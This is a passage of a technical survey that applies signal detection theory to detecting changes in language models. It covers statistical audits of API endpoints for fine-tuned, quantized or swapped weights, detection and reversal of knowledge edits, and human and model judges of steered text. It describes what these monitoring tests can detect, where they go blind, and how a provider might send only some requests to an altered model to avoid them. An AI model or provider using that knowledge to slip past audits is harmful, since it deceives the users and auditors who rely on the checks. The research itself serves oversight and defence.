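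An equivalence test addresses this. The researcher decides in advance the largest change that would count as negligible, and concludes that any change is negligible only if the 90% confidence interval for the change lies entirely within that margin. The next table shows how many trials are needed for an 80% chance of reaching that conclusion when the true change is zero.

| Margin for d′ | Trials of each kind, before and again after |
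|---|---|
| ±0.5 | about 270 |
| ±0.2 | about 1,700 |
| ±0.1 | about 6,600 |

Using the same items before and after the intervention reduces the number of trials needed, because differences in difficulty between items largely cancel out. If the two estimates of d′ correlate at 0.8, a fifth as many trials are enough.

By this standard, FLIPACT provides mixed evidence that distillation left sensitivity unchanged. The change in Mistral's slope, −0.17 with a standard error of 0.10, wasn't significant, but its 95% interval runs from about −0.37 to +0.03. Since the original slope was only 0.59, the model could have lost more than half of its sensitivity. The researchers' equivalence test was inconclusive for Mistral and Qwen3 8B. For Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, it limited the change to ±0.12, which is still a third of Gemma's original slope. The other benchmarks provide stronger evidence. On the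 five with usable answer probabilities, the change in AUC was within ±0.02 for all four models, equivalent to about ±0.12 in d′ when d′ is 1.5.

Cacioli studied temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token, and used simulations to set the margin before collecting data. Temperature should have moved only the criterion, with any change in AUC staying within the margin of 0.016. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 2.0 instead increased AUC by 0.07 to 0.15. But AUC here measured how well a model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones, and temperature changes the answers themselves. One model's accuracy fell from 59% to 34%, so the measurements before and after covered different sets of answers.

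## Statistical tests from outside: detecting fine-tuned and edited weights

An auditor outside the company that serves a model usually can't see the model's activations or weights. But the auditor can send the model the same prompts at two different times, or send them to both the model and a trusted copy, and run a statistical test on the outputs. The test then acts as the observer. The auditor sets its false-alarm rate in advance, often at 5%, and its hit rate is what statisticians call "power".

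### Power curves as psychometric functions

Plotting a test's power against the size of the change gives a psychometric function. When nothing has changed, the test still raises an alarm on 5% of checks, which is the guess rate. As the change grows, power rises towards 100%.

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin and colleagues derive this curve for the best possible test of a single output token. The weights change by an amount ε in some direction, and the auditor sends one prompt n times and records the first token of each reply. For small changes and many queries, their theorem gives

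power = Φ(ε√n · SNR − k)

The cut-off k is 1.64 for a 5% false-alarm rate and 2.33 for 1%. SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, measures how far a change of size 1 would shift the token probabilities, relative to the randomness of sampling. The formula has the same form as the matched-filter curve for steering, with d′ = ε√n · SNR.

The test reaches 50% power at ε = k/(√n · SNR), where n is the number of queries, so quadrupling n halves the threshold. Sizes in the next table are multiples of the change that the test detects half the time with 10 queries and a 5% false-alarm rate.

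| Size of change | 10 queries, 5% false alarms | 40 queries, 5% false alarms | 10 queries, 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 21% | 50% | 7% |
| 1 | 50% | 95% | 25% |
| 2 | 95% | over 99.9% | 83% |

The analogy with a human observer is weakest for these tests. A person's threshold also depends on conditions such as viewing time, but an auditor can keep lowering a test's threshold by making more queries. A threshold is therefore hard to interpret without the number of queries and the false-alarm rate. The threshold also depends on the auditor's access, because an API that returns log probabilities gives the auditor much more information per query than one that returns only a sampled token.

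If the change doesn't affect the model's responses to the chosen prompt, SNR is zero, and power stays at the false-alarm rate no matter how many queries the auditor sends. To do better than chance, the auditor has to try other prompts.

### Comparing two sets of responses

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the audit as a two-sample test, which asks whether two sets of responses come from the same distribution. Their main test works as follows:

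1. The auditor chooses a set of prompts. Gao and colleagues used 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages.
2. The auditor collects about 10 responses per prompt from the API and as many from a trusted copy of the model, each up to 50 tokens long.
3. For every two responses to the same prompt, the auditor counts the positions at which they have the same token. This count is their similarity.
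4. The test statistic is the average similarity within the first set, plus the average within the second, minus twice the average between the sets. It is close to zero if the two models are the same.
5. To find the cut-off, the auditor draws both sets from the trusted copy 1,000 times and notes the value that the statistic exceeds by chance 5% of the time.

The median power was 77.4% against models with watermarked output and quantized models, whose weights a provider stores less precisely to save money. At a 5% false-alarm rate, that corresponds to a d′ of about 2.4. Power was much lower against the mildest quantization, which halves the number of bits per weight.

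Gao and colleagues also tested Llama 3 8B at successive stages of fine-tuning, which comes closer to a strength sweep. Power was already above 50% after 42 training steps, even when they fine-tuned the model on code and tested it on Wikipedia text. The threshold must therefore be below 42 steps, but they didn't test any smaller changes.

They then tested 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models and flagged 11 as different from the weights Meta had released. At a 5% false-alarm rate, 31 tests would produce only about one or two false alarms, so most of these differences were probably real. The statistic also estimates how far apart two models are, and by this estimate some endpoints were further from Meta's weights than an entirely different model would have been.

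### When only some requests reach the altered model

A provider that wants to avoid detection could send only some requests to a cheaper model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues designed a test for this situation in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025). The auditor sends 100 ordinary user prompts to the API once each and generates 100 responses to each prompt with a trusted local copy of the advertised model. The auditor then uses the local copy to rank each token in every response among the possible next tokens, from most to least likely, and scores the response by the average logarithm of these ranks.

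For each prompt, the auditor calculates the percentile of the API's score among the 100 local scores. If the models are the same, these percentiles should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. A standard test, the Cramér–von Mises test, measures the departure from an even spread by putting the n percentiles in order, r₁ to rₙ, and calculating

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ]²

Zhu and colleagues varied the share of requests that went to the altered model from 0 to 100% and plotted the test's power against that share. The resulting curve is a psychometric function, with the share as the stimulus strength. They summarise each curve by the area under it, which is different from the area under an ROC curve. A test whose power stays at its false-alarm rate of 0.05 scores 0.05.

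| Altered model | Rank-based test | Model Equality Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, hidden jailbreak prompt | 0.89–0.90 | 0.77–0.80 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit weights | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit weights | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit weights | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit weights | 0.05 | 0.04 |

An area of 0.89 implies a threshold of about 11% of requests, if the curve is symmetrical and reaches 100%. The smaller areas are harder to interpret, since a curve that rises late and one that never gets very high can both have a small area. For Gemma with 8-bit weights, neither test did better than chance.

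A test set to a 5% false-alarm rate may have a different rate in practice. When Zhu and colleagues compared each model with itself on a different type of graphics processor, the rank-based test raised an alarm in 6% to 9% of trials and Model Equality Testing in 8% to 14%. Whether these are false alarms depends on what the auditor wants to detect, because the hardware did change. A third method, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the same scores, raised an alarm in at most 0.4% of trials. It also detected fewer real changes than the other two, which its stricter effective cut-off may partly explain. A stricter cut-off doesn't explain the rank-based test's advantage over Model Equality Testing, because Model Equality Testing raised more alarms when the model was unchanged.

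A test can also flag a model because of a trivial difference. Model Equality Testing flagged one provider's version of Mistral in every trial because the provider left out the space at the start of each response. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the test flagged the model in 21% of trials.

### Graded changes in TinyChange

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin et al.) introduced TinyChange, a benchmark that varies the size of a weight change over a wide range, which neither of the previous two studies did. It contains 58 altered versions of a model, with the size of the change increasing in powers of two. The changes include ordinary and LoRA fine-tuning, each for 1 to 512 steps, noise with a standard deviation from 2⁻¹⁵ to 1, and pruning of between 2⁻¹⁰ of the weights (about 0.1%) and all of them.

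Chauvin and colleagues applied the benchmark to five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. For each altered version, they ran 1,000 tests against the original and compared the results with 1,000 control trials, which tested the original against itself.

Their own test, log-probability tracking, collects 10 replies from each model to the letter "x". Identical requests don't return identical log probabilities, partly because a server processes each request together with others, so the researchers mixed their requests with simulated traffic. The test averages each token's log probability over the 10 replies. If a token is missing from the list that the API returns, the test uses the lowest value on the list instead. The statistic is the average absolute difference between the two models:

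S = average over tokens of |mean log probability in model 1 − mean log probability in model 2|

A permutation test provides the cut-off. It pools the 20 replies, repeatedly splits them at random into two groups of 10, and checks how often a random split gives a larger S than the real split.

The researchers compared this test with Model Equality Testing and with a test of the model's accuracy on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions. They counted a change as detectable if the AUC reached 0.9.

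| Test | Overall AUC | Smallest detectable pruning | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | 0.67 | 50% of weights | $146 |
| Algebra questions | 0.88 | 6.25% | $332 |
| Log-probability tracking | 0.92 | 0.1% or less | $0.14 |

For pruning, log-probability tracking was therefore at least 512 times as sensitive as Model Equality Testing. The ratio could be larger, because the benchmark tested no fraction smaller than 0.1%. It would probably shrink if Model Equality Testing used more queries, but that would widen the gap in cost. The overall AUC is less informative than these thresholds because it depends on the benchmark's mix of easy and hard changes.

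An AUC of 0.9 is a fairly lenient threshold. It corresponds to a d′ of 1.8 if the evidence is Gaussian with equal variance. A test with that sensitivity would detect 57% of changes at a 5% false-alarm rate but only 30% at 1%.

#### Why LoRA was hard to detect

All three tests had difficulty detecting LoRA fine-tuning. Chauvin and colleagues attribute this to the size of the weight changes, which they measured in Qwen 2.5 0.5B as the straight-line (L2) distance between the old and new weights.

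| Training steps | LoRA | Ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000000043 | 0.000013 |
| 16 | 0.000000095 | 0.00013 |
| 256 | 0.000014 | 0.0035 |

After 256 steps, LoRA had moved the weights about as far as a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, so the number of steps is a poor measure of strength when comparing the two methods. Zhu and colleagues also used LoRA, but with a learning rate 100 times higher and larger trainable matrices. Their test detected the change within the first pass through 500 examples, which fits this explanation.

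Distance is a better unit than steps but, like the length of a steering vector, it doesn't determine how much the output changes. That is why the formula for power includes SNR as well as ε. Plotting AUC against distance for both kinds of fine-tuning would show whether LoRA changes are harder to detect at the same size.

### Prompts on the border between two answers

Most APIs don't return log probabilities, so in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* Chauvin and colleagues looked for prompts that make sampled tokens more informative. At temperature zero, a model outputs its most probable token, so a small change in the weights doesn't affect the output when one token is clearly ahead. But when two tokens are almost tied, the output varies between identical requests, and a tiny change can make the model consistently output one of them. In theory, as the temperature approaches zero,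 the signal-to-noise ratio for almost any change grows without limit if the top tokens are exactly tied, but falls to zero if one is clearly ahead.

To find such "border inputs", the auditor sends many one-token prompts three times each and keeps those that produce more than one answer. The auditor then samples five of these prompts 50 times each to get a reference distribution. For each later check, the auditor takes three new samples per prompt and measures how far their distribution is from the reference.

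The simplest version of the test raises an alarm whenever an answer in one set of samples never appears in the other. With only three samples and two equally likely answers, all three samples are the same a quarter of the time, so at least one of five prompts would cause a false alarm on 76% of checks. The researchers therefore averaged the distances over the five prompts and varied the cut-off to get an ROC curve.

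They extended TinyChange to nine models and to smaller changes, such as pruning one weight in a million. The border-input test reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 per year of hourly checks. The best alternative that uses only output tokens, Model Equality Testing at temperature zero, reached 0.61 for the same money and 0.88 for $67. For a single step of fine-tuning, the border-input test had an AUC of 0.87.

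The method doesn't work on every endpoint, as the researchers found at least one border input on only 102 of 131 commercial endpoints. They monitored an earlier group of 53 endpoints for 23 days and identified eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, showing that the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a larger model.

### What a 1% false-alarm rate means in practice

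Continuous monitoring involves many checks and few real changes, so most alarms can be false even when the false-alarm rate is low. In their study of log-probability tracking, Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 endpoints every hour for a total of 42.8 endpoint-years, or about 375,000 checks, and identified 37 suspected changes.

Suppose all 37 were real, there were no others, and the test detected every one. With a 1% false-alarm rate, the other checks would produce about 3,750 false alarms, so only about 1% of alarms would indicate a real change.

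| Procedure, with 1% false alarms per test | False alarms | Real changes detected | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every hour | 3,750 | 37 | 1% |
| Check once a day | 156 | 37 | 19% |
| Check every hour and confirm each alarm with a second, independent test | 37 | 37 | 50% |

With only one test, the auditor would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 10,000 for half the alarms to be correct. At that rate, a test with an AUC of 0.9 would detect only about 3% of changes. Detecting 90% of them would require a d′ of 5, which is equivalent to an AUC of 0.9998.

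In their actual monitoring, Chauvin and colleagues used a far stricter cut-off than 1%. They compared the last 24 hourly replies with the 24 before them, and flagged a change only if S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means token probabilities changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average. This cut-off protects against false alarms but would probably miss the small changes that the test detected in the benchmark, so the 37 suspected changes may be only the largest ones. The researchers couldn't verify them because the providers that replied declined to give details.

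Consecutive checks also aren't independent, because their windows overlap. False alarms would tend to cluster, so an auditor would investigate fewer separate incidents than one would expect from the table.

### Detecting edited facts

A successful knowledge edit changes the answers to a few questions and ideally nothing else, so a test that sends only the letter "x" might not detect it. TinyChange contains no such edits. Edits often have side effects, however. Mao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *EditRisk-Bench*, edited Llama 3 8B with ROME, a method that changes a single weight matrix to replace a fact. The model then gave the new answer 99% of the time, but its score for keeping unrelated answers unchanged was 42%. An outside test might therefore detect such an edit without asking about the edited fact.

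Most detectors of edits examine one fact at a time. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) describes a classifier that predicts whether a model's answer comes from its original training or from an edit. It uses the activations in the last layer, the 1,000 highest next-token probabilities, or both. Because the classifier needs labelled examples, an auditor who doesn't know which facts were edited has to make edits in a related model and train the classifier on those.

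*How to Make LLMs Forget* (2024) uses only the ten highest probabilities. It targets edits that put the new fact in the prompt and leave the weights unchanged.

Probabilities help detect edits because some editing methods make a model unusually confident in the new answer. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (Holmov, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) compared the probability of original facts before editing with that of edited facts afterwards. In GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, the average rose from 0.045 to 0.87 with ROME and to 0.61 with MEMIT. In Llama 3.2 3B, it rose only from 0.00002 to 0.0002 with ROME.

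The reported size of the ROME effect is 3.78 for GPT-2 XL and 0.34 for Llama, but these values seem to have been calculated by dividing by the spread of the differences between facts. The reported averages and spreads give a d_a of about 5.3 for ROME in GPT-2 XL, 2.1 for MEMIT in the same model, and 0.5 for ROME in Llama. A detector based on this probability alone could therefore be almost perfect for one model and weak for another. The Llama values are puzzling because a probability of 0.0002 is very low for an answer that the model now prefers.

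### Tracing an edit in the weights

An auditor with access to the weights may be able to find out what someone changed. *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (2026) shows that the weight updates from common editing methods reveal the edited data, including private information the editor wanted to remove. Recovering this data requires the update itself, which an auditor who has both the original and edited weights can calculate by subtraction.

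In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) describe a method that needs only the edited weights. They made hundreds of edits, inserted each edited matrix into the model in turn, and trained other weights in the model to output the answer that edit had introduced. They then tested the method on new edits, to the kinds of fact used in training and to other kinds.

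| Editing method and model | Answer named, same kinds of fact | Answer named, other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| ROME, Llama 3 8B | 96.5% | 91.2% |
| MEND, GPT-J 6B | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 91.2% | 83.4% |
| MEMIT, Mistral 7B | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B | 2.8% | 0.1% |

MEND uses a second neural network to calculate the weight changes. AlphaEdit restricts the changes to directions that should leave other stored facts intact. Youssef and colleagues suggest their method fails on AlphaEdit because AlphaEdit makes the new answer less dominant in the weights.

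These percentages measure identification. The method assumes that someone has edited the matrix, so it would also give an answer for an unedited matrix, much as a model names a concept when researchers begin its reply with "Yes, I detect an injected thought".

Youssef and colleagues also found a possible sign that a weight matrix has been edited. They broke the matrix down into simple components and removed up to 15 of the largest. GPT-J then produced an average of 2.46 different continuations of unrelated text when the matrix had been edited and 1.37 when it hadn't. For Llama 3 8B, the averages were 1.84 and 1.36. Averages don't show how often the sign would mislead an auditor who has only one model to check, so hit and false-alarm rates would be more useful.

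### Reversing an edit

Removing the largest components can also undo an edit. With 15 removed, Llama 3 8B returned to its original answer for 80% of ROME edits and still gave the new answer for 6%. Restoring 64% of the original answers after AlphaEdit required removing 2,162 components.

Holmov and colleagues trained a single mask that switches off a small share of the positions in the edited matrix, usually less than 10%. The mask made the models prefer the original answer again for 68% to 82% of the edits it wasn't trained on. Edits of different facts therefore depend partly on the same weights, and a detector could check those weights first.

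An edited model can return to its original answer without any change to its weights. Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, trained a short sequence of input vectors to place before a question. With these vectors, edited models gave their original answer to 80% of questions about facts that weren't in the training set. A text prompt, which an auditor could use through an ordinary API, recovered the original answer to 49%.

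An auditor can't detect edits just by checking which answers change when the prompt is added, because the prompt can also change an unedited model's answers. When Baser and colleagues applied the method to unedited models, which serve as control trials, the number of facts the models recalled increased by 54%.

### Whether edits have a detection threshold

None of these studies measures detection at several edit strengths, so none provides a threshold. *Has this Fact been Edited?* fixes the number of edits at 1,000 and keeps only those that succeeded, which left 127 in one condition. Dropping the failed edits removes the weak ones that a threshold measurement would need. Youssef and colleagues tested their reversal method on single edits and on sets of 1,000, but on nothing in between. They did vary the number of components removed, but this changes the strength of the reversal, not of the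 edit.

The number of edits would be one possible scale. Since the 1,000 LoRA edits in Anand's experiment roughly tripled perplexity, an outside test might well detect a long series. For a single edit, researchers could multiply the weight change ΔW by a factor t between 0 and 1. In the simplest editing method, the output for the edited query is then

(W + tΔW)k = Wk + t(u − Wk)

which moves steadily from the old stored value Wk to the new one, u. At each t, they could measure how often the model gives the new answer and how often a detector flags the fact, using unedited facts as control trials.

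The two thresholds may be far apart for some methods. In Baser and colleagues' tests, AlphaEdit changed 92% to 97% of answers, about as many as MEMIT. But Youssef and colleagues' tracing method could almost never recover AlphaEdit's edits from the weights.

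## How human and model observers differ

Several research groups have shown people text from steered models, mostly to check that the steering worked. Their results give some idea of what readers perceive, but none measured whether readers can detect the steering.

### Rating steered text

Diallo and colleagues gave each of their 190 participants 48 texts written in response to the same prompt. Of these, 42 came from a steered model (six emotions at seven strengths) and six were copies of one unsteered text. Participants rated, on sliders from 0 to 7, how strongly each text conveyed each of the six emotions and how comprehensible it was. The texts came in random order, and the researchers introduced the study as one about emotions in writing, so readers were effectively blind to the steering strength, λ.

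For five of the six emotions, the average rating of the target emotion rose with λ:

| Steered towards | Rating at λ = 0 | Rating at λ = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.75 | 4.86 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 4.80 |
| Joy | 2.57 | 3.83 |
| Sadness | 1.35 | 3.54 |
| Anger | 0.91 | 3.10 |
| Surprise | 1.47 | 1.18 |

Joy peaked at 4.63 when λ was 0.30 and then fell. Comprehensibility held up to a λ of about 0.15 and declined after that.

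These averages are easier to interpret than the effect sizes in the paper's abstract, 0.616 for disgust and 0.540 for fear. In the full analysis, these measure the effect of the target emotion, averaged over all strengths. The effect of strength, averaged over all target emotions, is 0.291 for disgust and 0.113 for fear.

Ratings of emotional intensity don't measure whether readers can detect an intervention. People write angry and disgusted texts too, so a reader can rate a text 4.9 for disgust without suspecting that anyone has altered a model. Conversely, steering towards surprise didn't make texts seem more surprising, but text quality fell more steeply for surprise and disgust than for the other emotions. A reader looking for signs of tampering might well notice that damage.

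Individual readers also disagreed a good deal. Diallo and colleagues measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the texts. A single reader's ratings had a reliability between 0.24 and 0.43 for five of the emotions, and 0.05 for surprise. Averaging the ratings of ten readers raised the reliability to between 0.71 and 0.87 for those five emotions, and to 0.28 for surprise.

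If readers' errors are independent, averaging ten readers' judgments similarly gives √10 times the sensitivity of one reader. A reader with a d′ of 1 picks the altered text from a pair 76% of the time, but a panel of ten such readers would be right about 99% of the time. An intervention strength that a panel detects easily may therefore be close to the threshold for one person.

### Choosing between two texts

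In *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of giving a model an emotional tone. Five members of the research team each judged 200 pairs of texts, choosing which expressed the target emotion more strongly and which was more fluent. Some pairs came from different methods and others from the same method at different strengths. With steering vectors, the judges chose the text with the stronger injection more often as the strength increased.

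The second kind of pair measures how well raters can tell two steering strengths apart, much like the task in which Llama 3.1 8B had to choose the stronger of two injections. These pairs can't provide a detection threshold because none of them included unsteered text. The raters also knew what the research was about, and the paper doesn't report whether the interface hid which method produced each text.

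*Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models* had a better control. It changed one neuron in Qwen3.5 4B to make a chat character more distant. In a blind comparison, a reviewer saw a steered reply next to one produced by an equally strong change to a random neuron, and could answer "about the same". Many pairs looked the same, but when the reviewer saw a difference, the steered reply usually seemed more distant. Only one reviewer's answers are on record.

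Both replies came from altered models, so the general effect of disturbing neurons can't explain the reviewer's choices. But the "about the same" option reintroduces a criterion, since a cautious reviewer will choose it whenever the difference is small. Without that option, the reviewer would have had to guess when unsure, and weak sensitivity would have shown up as an above-chance score.

Three language models also rated the replies blind, scoring distance from 1 to 5. Their average ratings were 2.6 to 3.0 for the steered neuron and 1.2 to 2.0 for the random ones. These averages don't contradict the human result, because an average of 2.9 could come from half the replies scoring 1 and the other half 4.8, in which case many individual pairs would look the same.

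*Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (Zeng, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) has the design closest to a human forced choice. The researchers steered models that produce both text and images. They gave a judge, Gemini 3.7 Flash, a steered and an unsteered output for the same prompt, unlabelled and in random order. The judge chose which output showed more of one end of a concept, such as "happy" on a scale from sad to happy. The researchers picked the end at random, so the steered output was the right answer only about half the time, and a judge that always picked the odder output would have been right on about half the pairs. They also compared Gemini's choices with those of human raters.

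However, the lower end of the curve depends on how often the judge answers "tie", because the researchers scored ties as wrong. When steering has no effect, a judge who always guesses scores 50%, and one who always answers "tie" scores zero.

| Study | Human readers | Blind | Comparison text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diallo and colleagues | 190 participants | Yes | Unsteered |
| Banayeeanzade and colleagues | Five researchers | Not stated | Other steered texts |
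| *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models* | One on record | Yes | Random neuron steered |

There appears to be no published experiment in which people had to say which of two texts came from a steered, fine-tuned or edited model. Such an experiment would need carefully chosen comparison texts. If a text steered towards anger is paired with a neutral one, readers can succeed by recognising anger, so a better comparison is a text that the unaltered model wrote when asked for an angry tone. Similarly, readers may notice that an edited model's answer is false but have no way of knowing that an edit caused the error, so the other text should contain an ordinary mistake.

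### How well model judges agree with people

Most steering studies rely on a language model to judge the outputs and check a sample of its judgements against people. The agreement figures are hard to compare because they use different measures. Cohen's κ corrects the observed agreement p for the agreement e expected by chance:

κ = (p − e) / (1 − e)

Zeng and colleagues report a κ of 0.62 between their judge and people. In *TRUSTMI*, Lasnier, Froger and colleagues (2026) steered how much an assistant trusts its user, and compared their judge's choices with people's on 60 pairs of steered and unsteered replies. The two agreed on 78.3% of pairs (±10.4 points), which is a κ of about 0.57 if chance agreement is 50%. κ would probably have been lower if the sample had included ties, which are the hardest cases.

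A high percentage of agreement can also mislead, because chance agreement depends on how common each label is. Suppose a judge and a human annotator agree on 94% of outputs. If the two labels are equally common, κ is 0.88. If both observers instead gave one of the labels to 90% of the outputs, they would agree on 82% by chance, and κ would be 0.67.

Agreement also provides little evidence about which judge is right. If Lasnier and colleagues' judge and the human raters were equally accurate and made independent errors, 78.3% agreement would mean that each was right about 88% of the time, since they would agree when both were right or both were wrong. If they shared some errors, both could be less accurate than that.

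People can agree closely when the question is clear. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026), two annotators scored 180 responses for specific behaviours without knowing which model had written them or how strongly it had been steered. Their agreement was between 0.90 and 0.93 on three measures. In the comparisons by Banayeeanzade and colleagues, raters judged the strength of an emotion. Their Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.59, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

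A model judge and a person can also differ in their criterion. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), 23 people who didn't know the steering method rated the fluency of steered responses 0.33 points higher than the model judge did, on a scale from 0 to 2. The two sets of scores had a low correlation. A ceiling effect explains this better than the people's leniency, which is the paper's explanation. People gave the maximum score to 77% of the responses and so hardly distinguished between them, while leniency that adds a constant to every score would leave the correlation unchanged. Real disagreement could also have contributed.

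In the same study, raters who lacked suitable guidance systematically marked down the out-of-place insertions that steering is designed to produce. This is weak evidence that people notice steering.

#### Similar curves can hide different thresholds

Diallo and colleagues compared their human ratings with an automatic emotion classifier. The correlation was 0.985 for disgust, 0.973 for fear and 0.157 for surprise, with an average of 0.776 over the six emotions. They calculated each correlation from only eight pairs of averages, one for each strength, so it mainly shows whether the human ratings and the classifier's scores both rise with strength. Curves with quite different shapes can still correlate highly. For example, across eight evenly spaced strengths starting at zero, the strength and its square correlate at 0.96.

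The human and classifier curves differed in ways that would matter for a threshold. The classifier's scores for disgust and fear approached their maximum, while the average human rating never exceeded 5 out of 7. Steering towards anger raised the classifier's anger score only from about 0.05 to 0.2, and raised its disgust score from 0.2 to just above 0.5. People perceived more anger, disgust and sadness in the same texts.

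The response format probably explains part of this difference. The classifier divides a total probability of 1 among the emotions, so a higher score for disgust leaves less for anger. People had a separate slider for each emotion and could raise several at once.

### Testing the theory's assumptions on models

Signal detection theory was developed for people, and two of its assumptions need checking before researchers apply it to models. The first is that the evidence varies by the same amount whether or not a signal is present. The second is that a change in bias does not change sensitivity.

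Cacioli tested the first assumption on three models with 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures, or 168,000 trials. A correct answer counted as the signal, and the evidence was the average log probability of the tokens in the model's answer. The slopes of z(H) against z(FA) were between 0.52 and 0.84, so the evidence varied about 1.2 to 1.9 times as much for correct answers as for incorrect ones. The slopes were lowest in the two models trained to follow instructions. The base model's slope was close to 0.8, a typical value for human recognition memory.

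A low slope makes the ordinary d′ more dependent on the cut-off. If an observer becomes stricter and false alarms fall from 16% to 0.1%, d′ rises by 0.4 with a slope of 0.8 and by 1.0 with a slope of 0.52, although the evidence is the same. Models that report injected concepts tend to have very few false alarms, so their d′ values could be too high by a similar amount if their slopes are equally low. Cacioli's data don't show whether they are, because the signal in those data is a correct answer rather than an injected concept.

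Cacioli also checked whether two designs gave the same sensitivity, as the theory predicts:

| Model | d_a from the probability of its own answer | d′ from choosing among four answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-trained | 1.39 | 3.31 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-trained | 1.97 | 2.85 |
| Llama 3 8B, base version | 1.45 | 1.91 |

The two measures rank the models differently. This is partly a ceiling effect, because the first model chose correctly 97.5% of the time. The tasks also use different wrong answers. In the first task, the model produced the wrong answers itself, so it must have assigned them fairly high probability. When Cacioli compared correct answers with the model's own errors, using fixed wordings, d_a was close to zero in most conditions, but it rose to between 1.7 and 3.4 with randomly chosen wrong answers.

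#### Moving the criterion

Laubrock tested the second assumption in the experiments on recognising AI texts by changing things that should affect only the criterion. Reversing the order of the two possible answers moved c by an average of 0.78 and d′ by 0.16. For one base model, OLMo 2 7B, reversing the order changed the share of short chat messages that it labelled as AI from 89% to zero.

Changing the stated share of AI texts also mainly shifted the criterion (c), although d′ often changed a little too. In the 14 comparisons where the model's answers varied enough for c to move freely, c shifted every time and d′ shifted only three times. The theory therefore holds approximately, and it holds best when the model's answers vary.

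Laubrock's data suggest how such a change can affect sensitivity. For an ideal observer, raising the share from 20% to 80% adds the same amount to the log-odds of "AI" for every text:

ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.2/0.8) = ln 16 ≈ 2.77

Shifting every text by the same amount doesn't change which texts look most AI-like, so d′ stays the same. The base models shifted by 0.18 to 1.40, almost equally for every text. After post-training, five of the six models shifted by 3.67 to 10.93, and the amount varied considerably between texts. Unequal shifts can change the order of the texts, which changes d′.

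When Cacioli told the two instruction-trained models to answer conservatively, their criterion barely moved (by 0.01 to 0.11), but their sensitivity fell by 0.11 to 0.25. Researchers who want to shift a model's criterion should therefore measure both, rather than assume that the instruction worked as it would with a person.

### When steering alters the judge

In an ordinary perception experiment, a stimulus such as a flash of light doesn't change how the observer makes decisions. Steering can change both the stimulus and how the model judges it. A closer human equivalent would be asking people whether the drinks they just had contained alcohol, since alcohol can also affect their judgment.

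For judgements about text, researchers can separate the two effects by crossing them. They take texts from the altered and the unaltered model, and have each model judge both kinds. The yes-rates in this table are invented:

| Judge | "Altered" for unaltered text | "Altered" for altered text | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered model | 2% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Altered model | 35% | 40% | 0.13 |

An experiment that switched steering on for the whole trial would compare only the 2% with the 40% and get a d′ of 1.80. Most of that comes from the steered judge being more likely to say yes. Steering also made the judge worse at telling the texts apart.

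A loss of this kind seems realistic, since in experiments by McKenzie and colleagues, an unsteered copy of Llama 3.3 70B restarted off-topic answers several times as often as the steered model did. Diallo and colleagues had both people and the model that wrote the emotional texts grade the texts' comprehensibility, and the model's scores began to fall at about the same steering strength as people's. Such grading is meaningful only if the steering is off while the model grades, because otherwise the scores reflect damage to both the text and the grader.

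Crossing doesn't work when the model has to detect a vector in its own activations, because an uninjected judge has nothing to detect. Unrelated control questions are therefore still needed, even if the injection stops before the question.

### Noise, lapses and practice

A person who reads the same text twice may give two different answers, because attention and memory fluctuate. A model at temperature zero normally gives the same answer both times. Its evidence varies only because the items differ, whereas a person's evidence also varies from within. If an intervention raises the average evidence by Δ,

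d′ = Δ / √(σ_items² + σ_internal²)

Suppose Δ is 2, the items have a spread of 1, and the person's internal noise also has a spread of 1. The person's d′ is 1.4, while a model with the same Δ and no internal noise has a d′ of 2. If the items instead have a spread of 4, the person's d′ falls to 0.49 and the model's to 0.50, so the model's advantage nearly disappears. If the experimenter repeats a single item, the person's d′ is 2, while the model gives the same answer on every trial and has no finite d′. People and models can therefore be compared meaningfully only if they judge the same items.

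At higher temperatures a model's answers vary because they are sampled, and the researcher can often calculate this randomness. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 30%, reading that probability is more precise than estimating it from 100 sampled answers. For people, the nearest equivalent is to present every trial twice and see how often the answers match.

Lapses differ in a similar way. A person who presses the wrong button will probably get the next identical trial right, but a model that misreads a prompt at temperature zero will misread it every time. Estimating a model's lapse rate therefore requires many different prompts, because repeating one prompt doesn't show how common such errors are.

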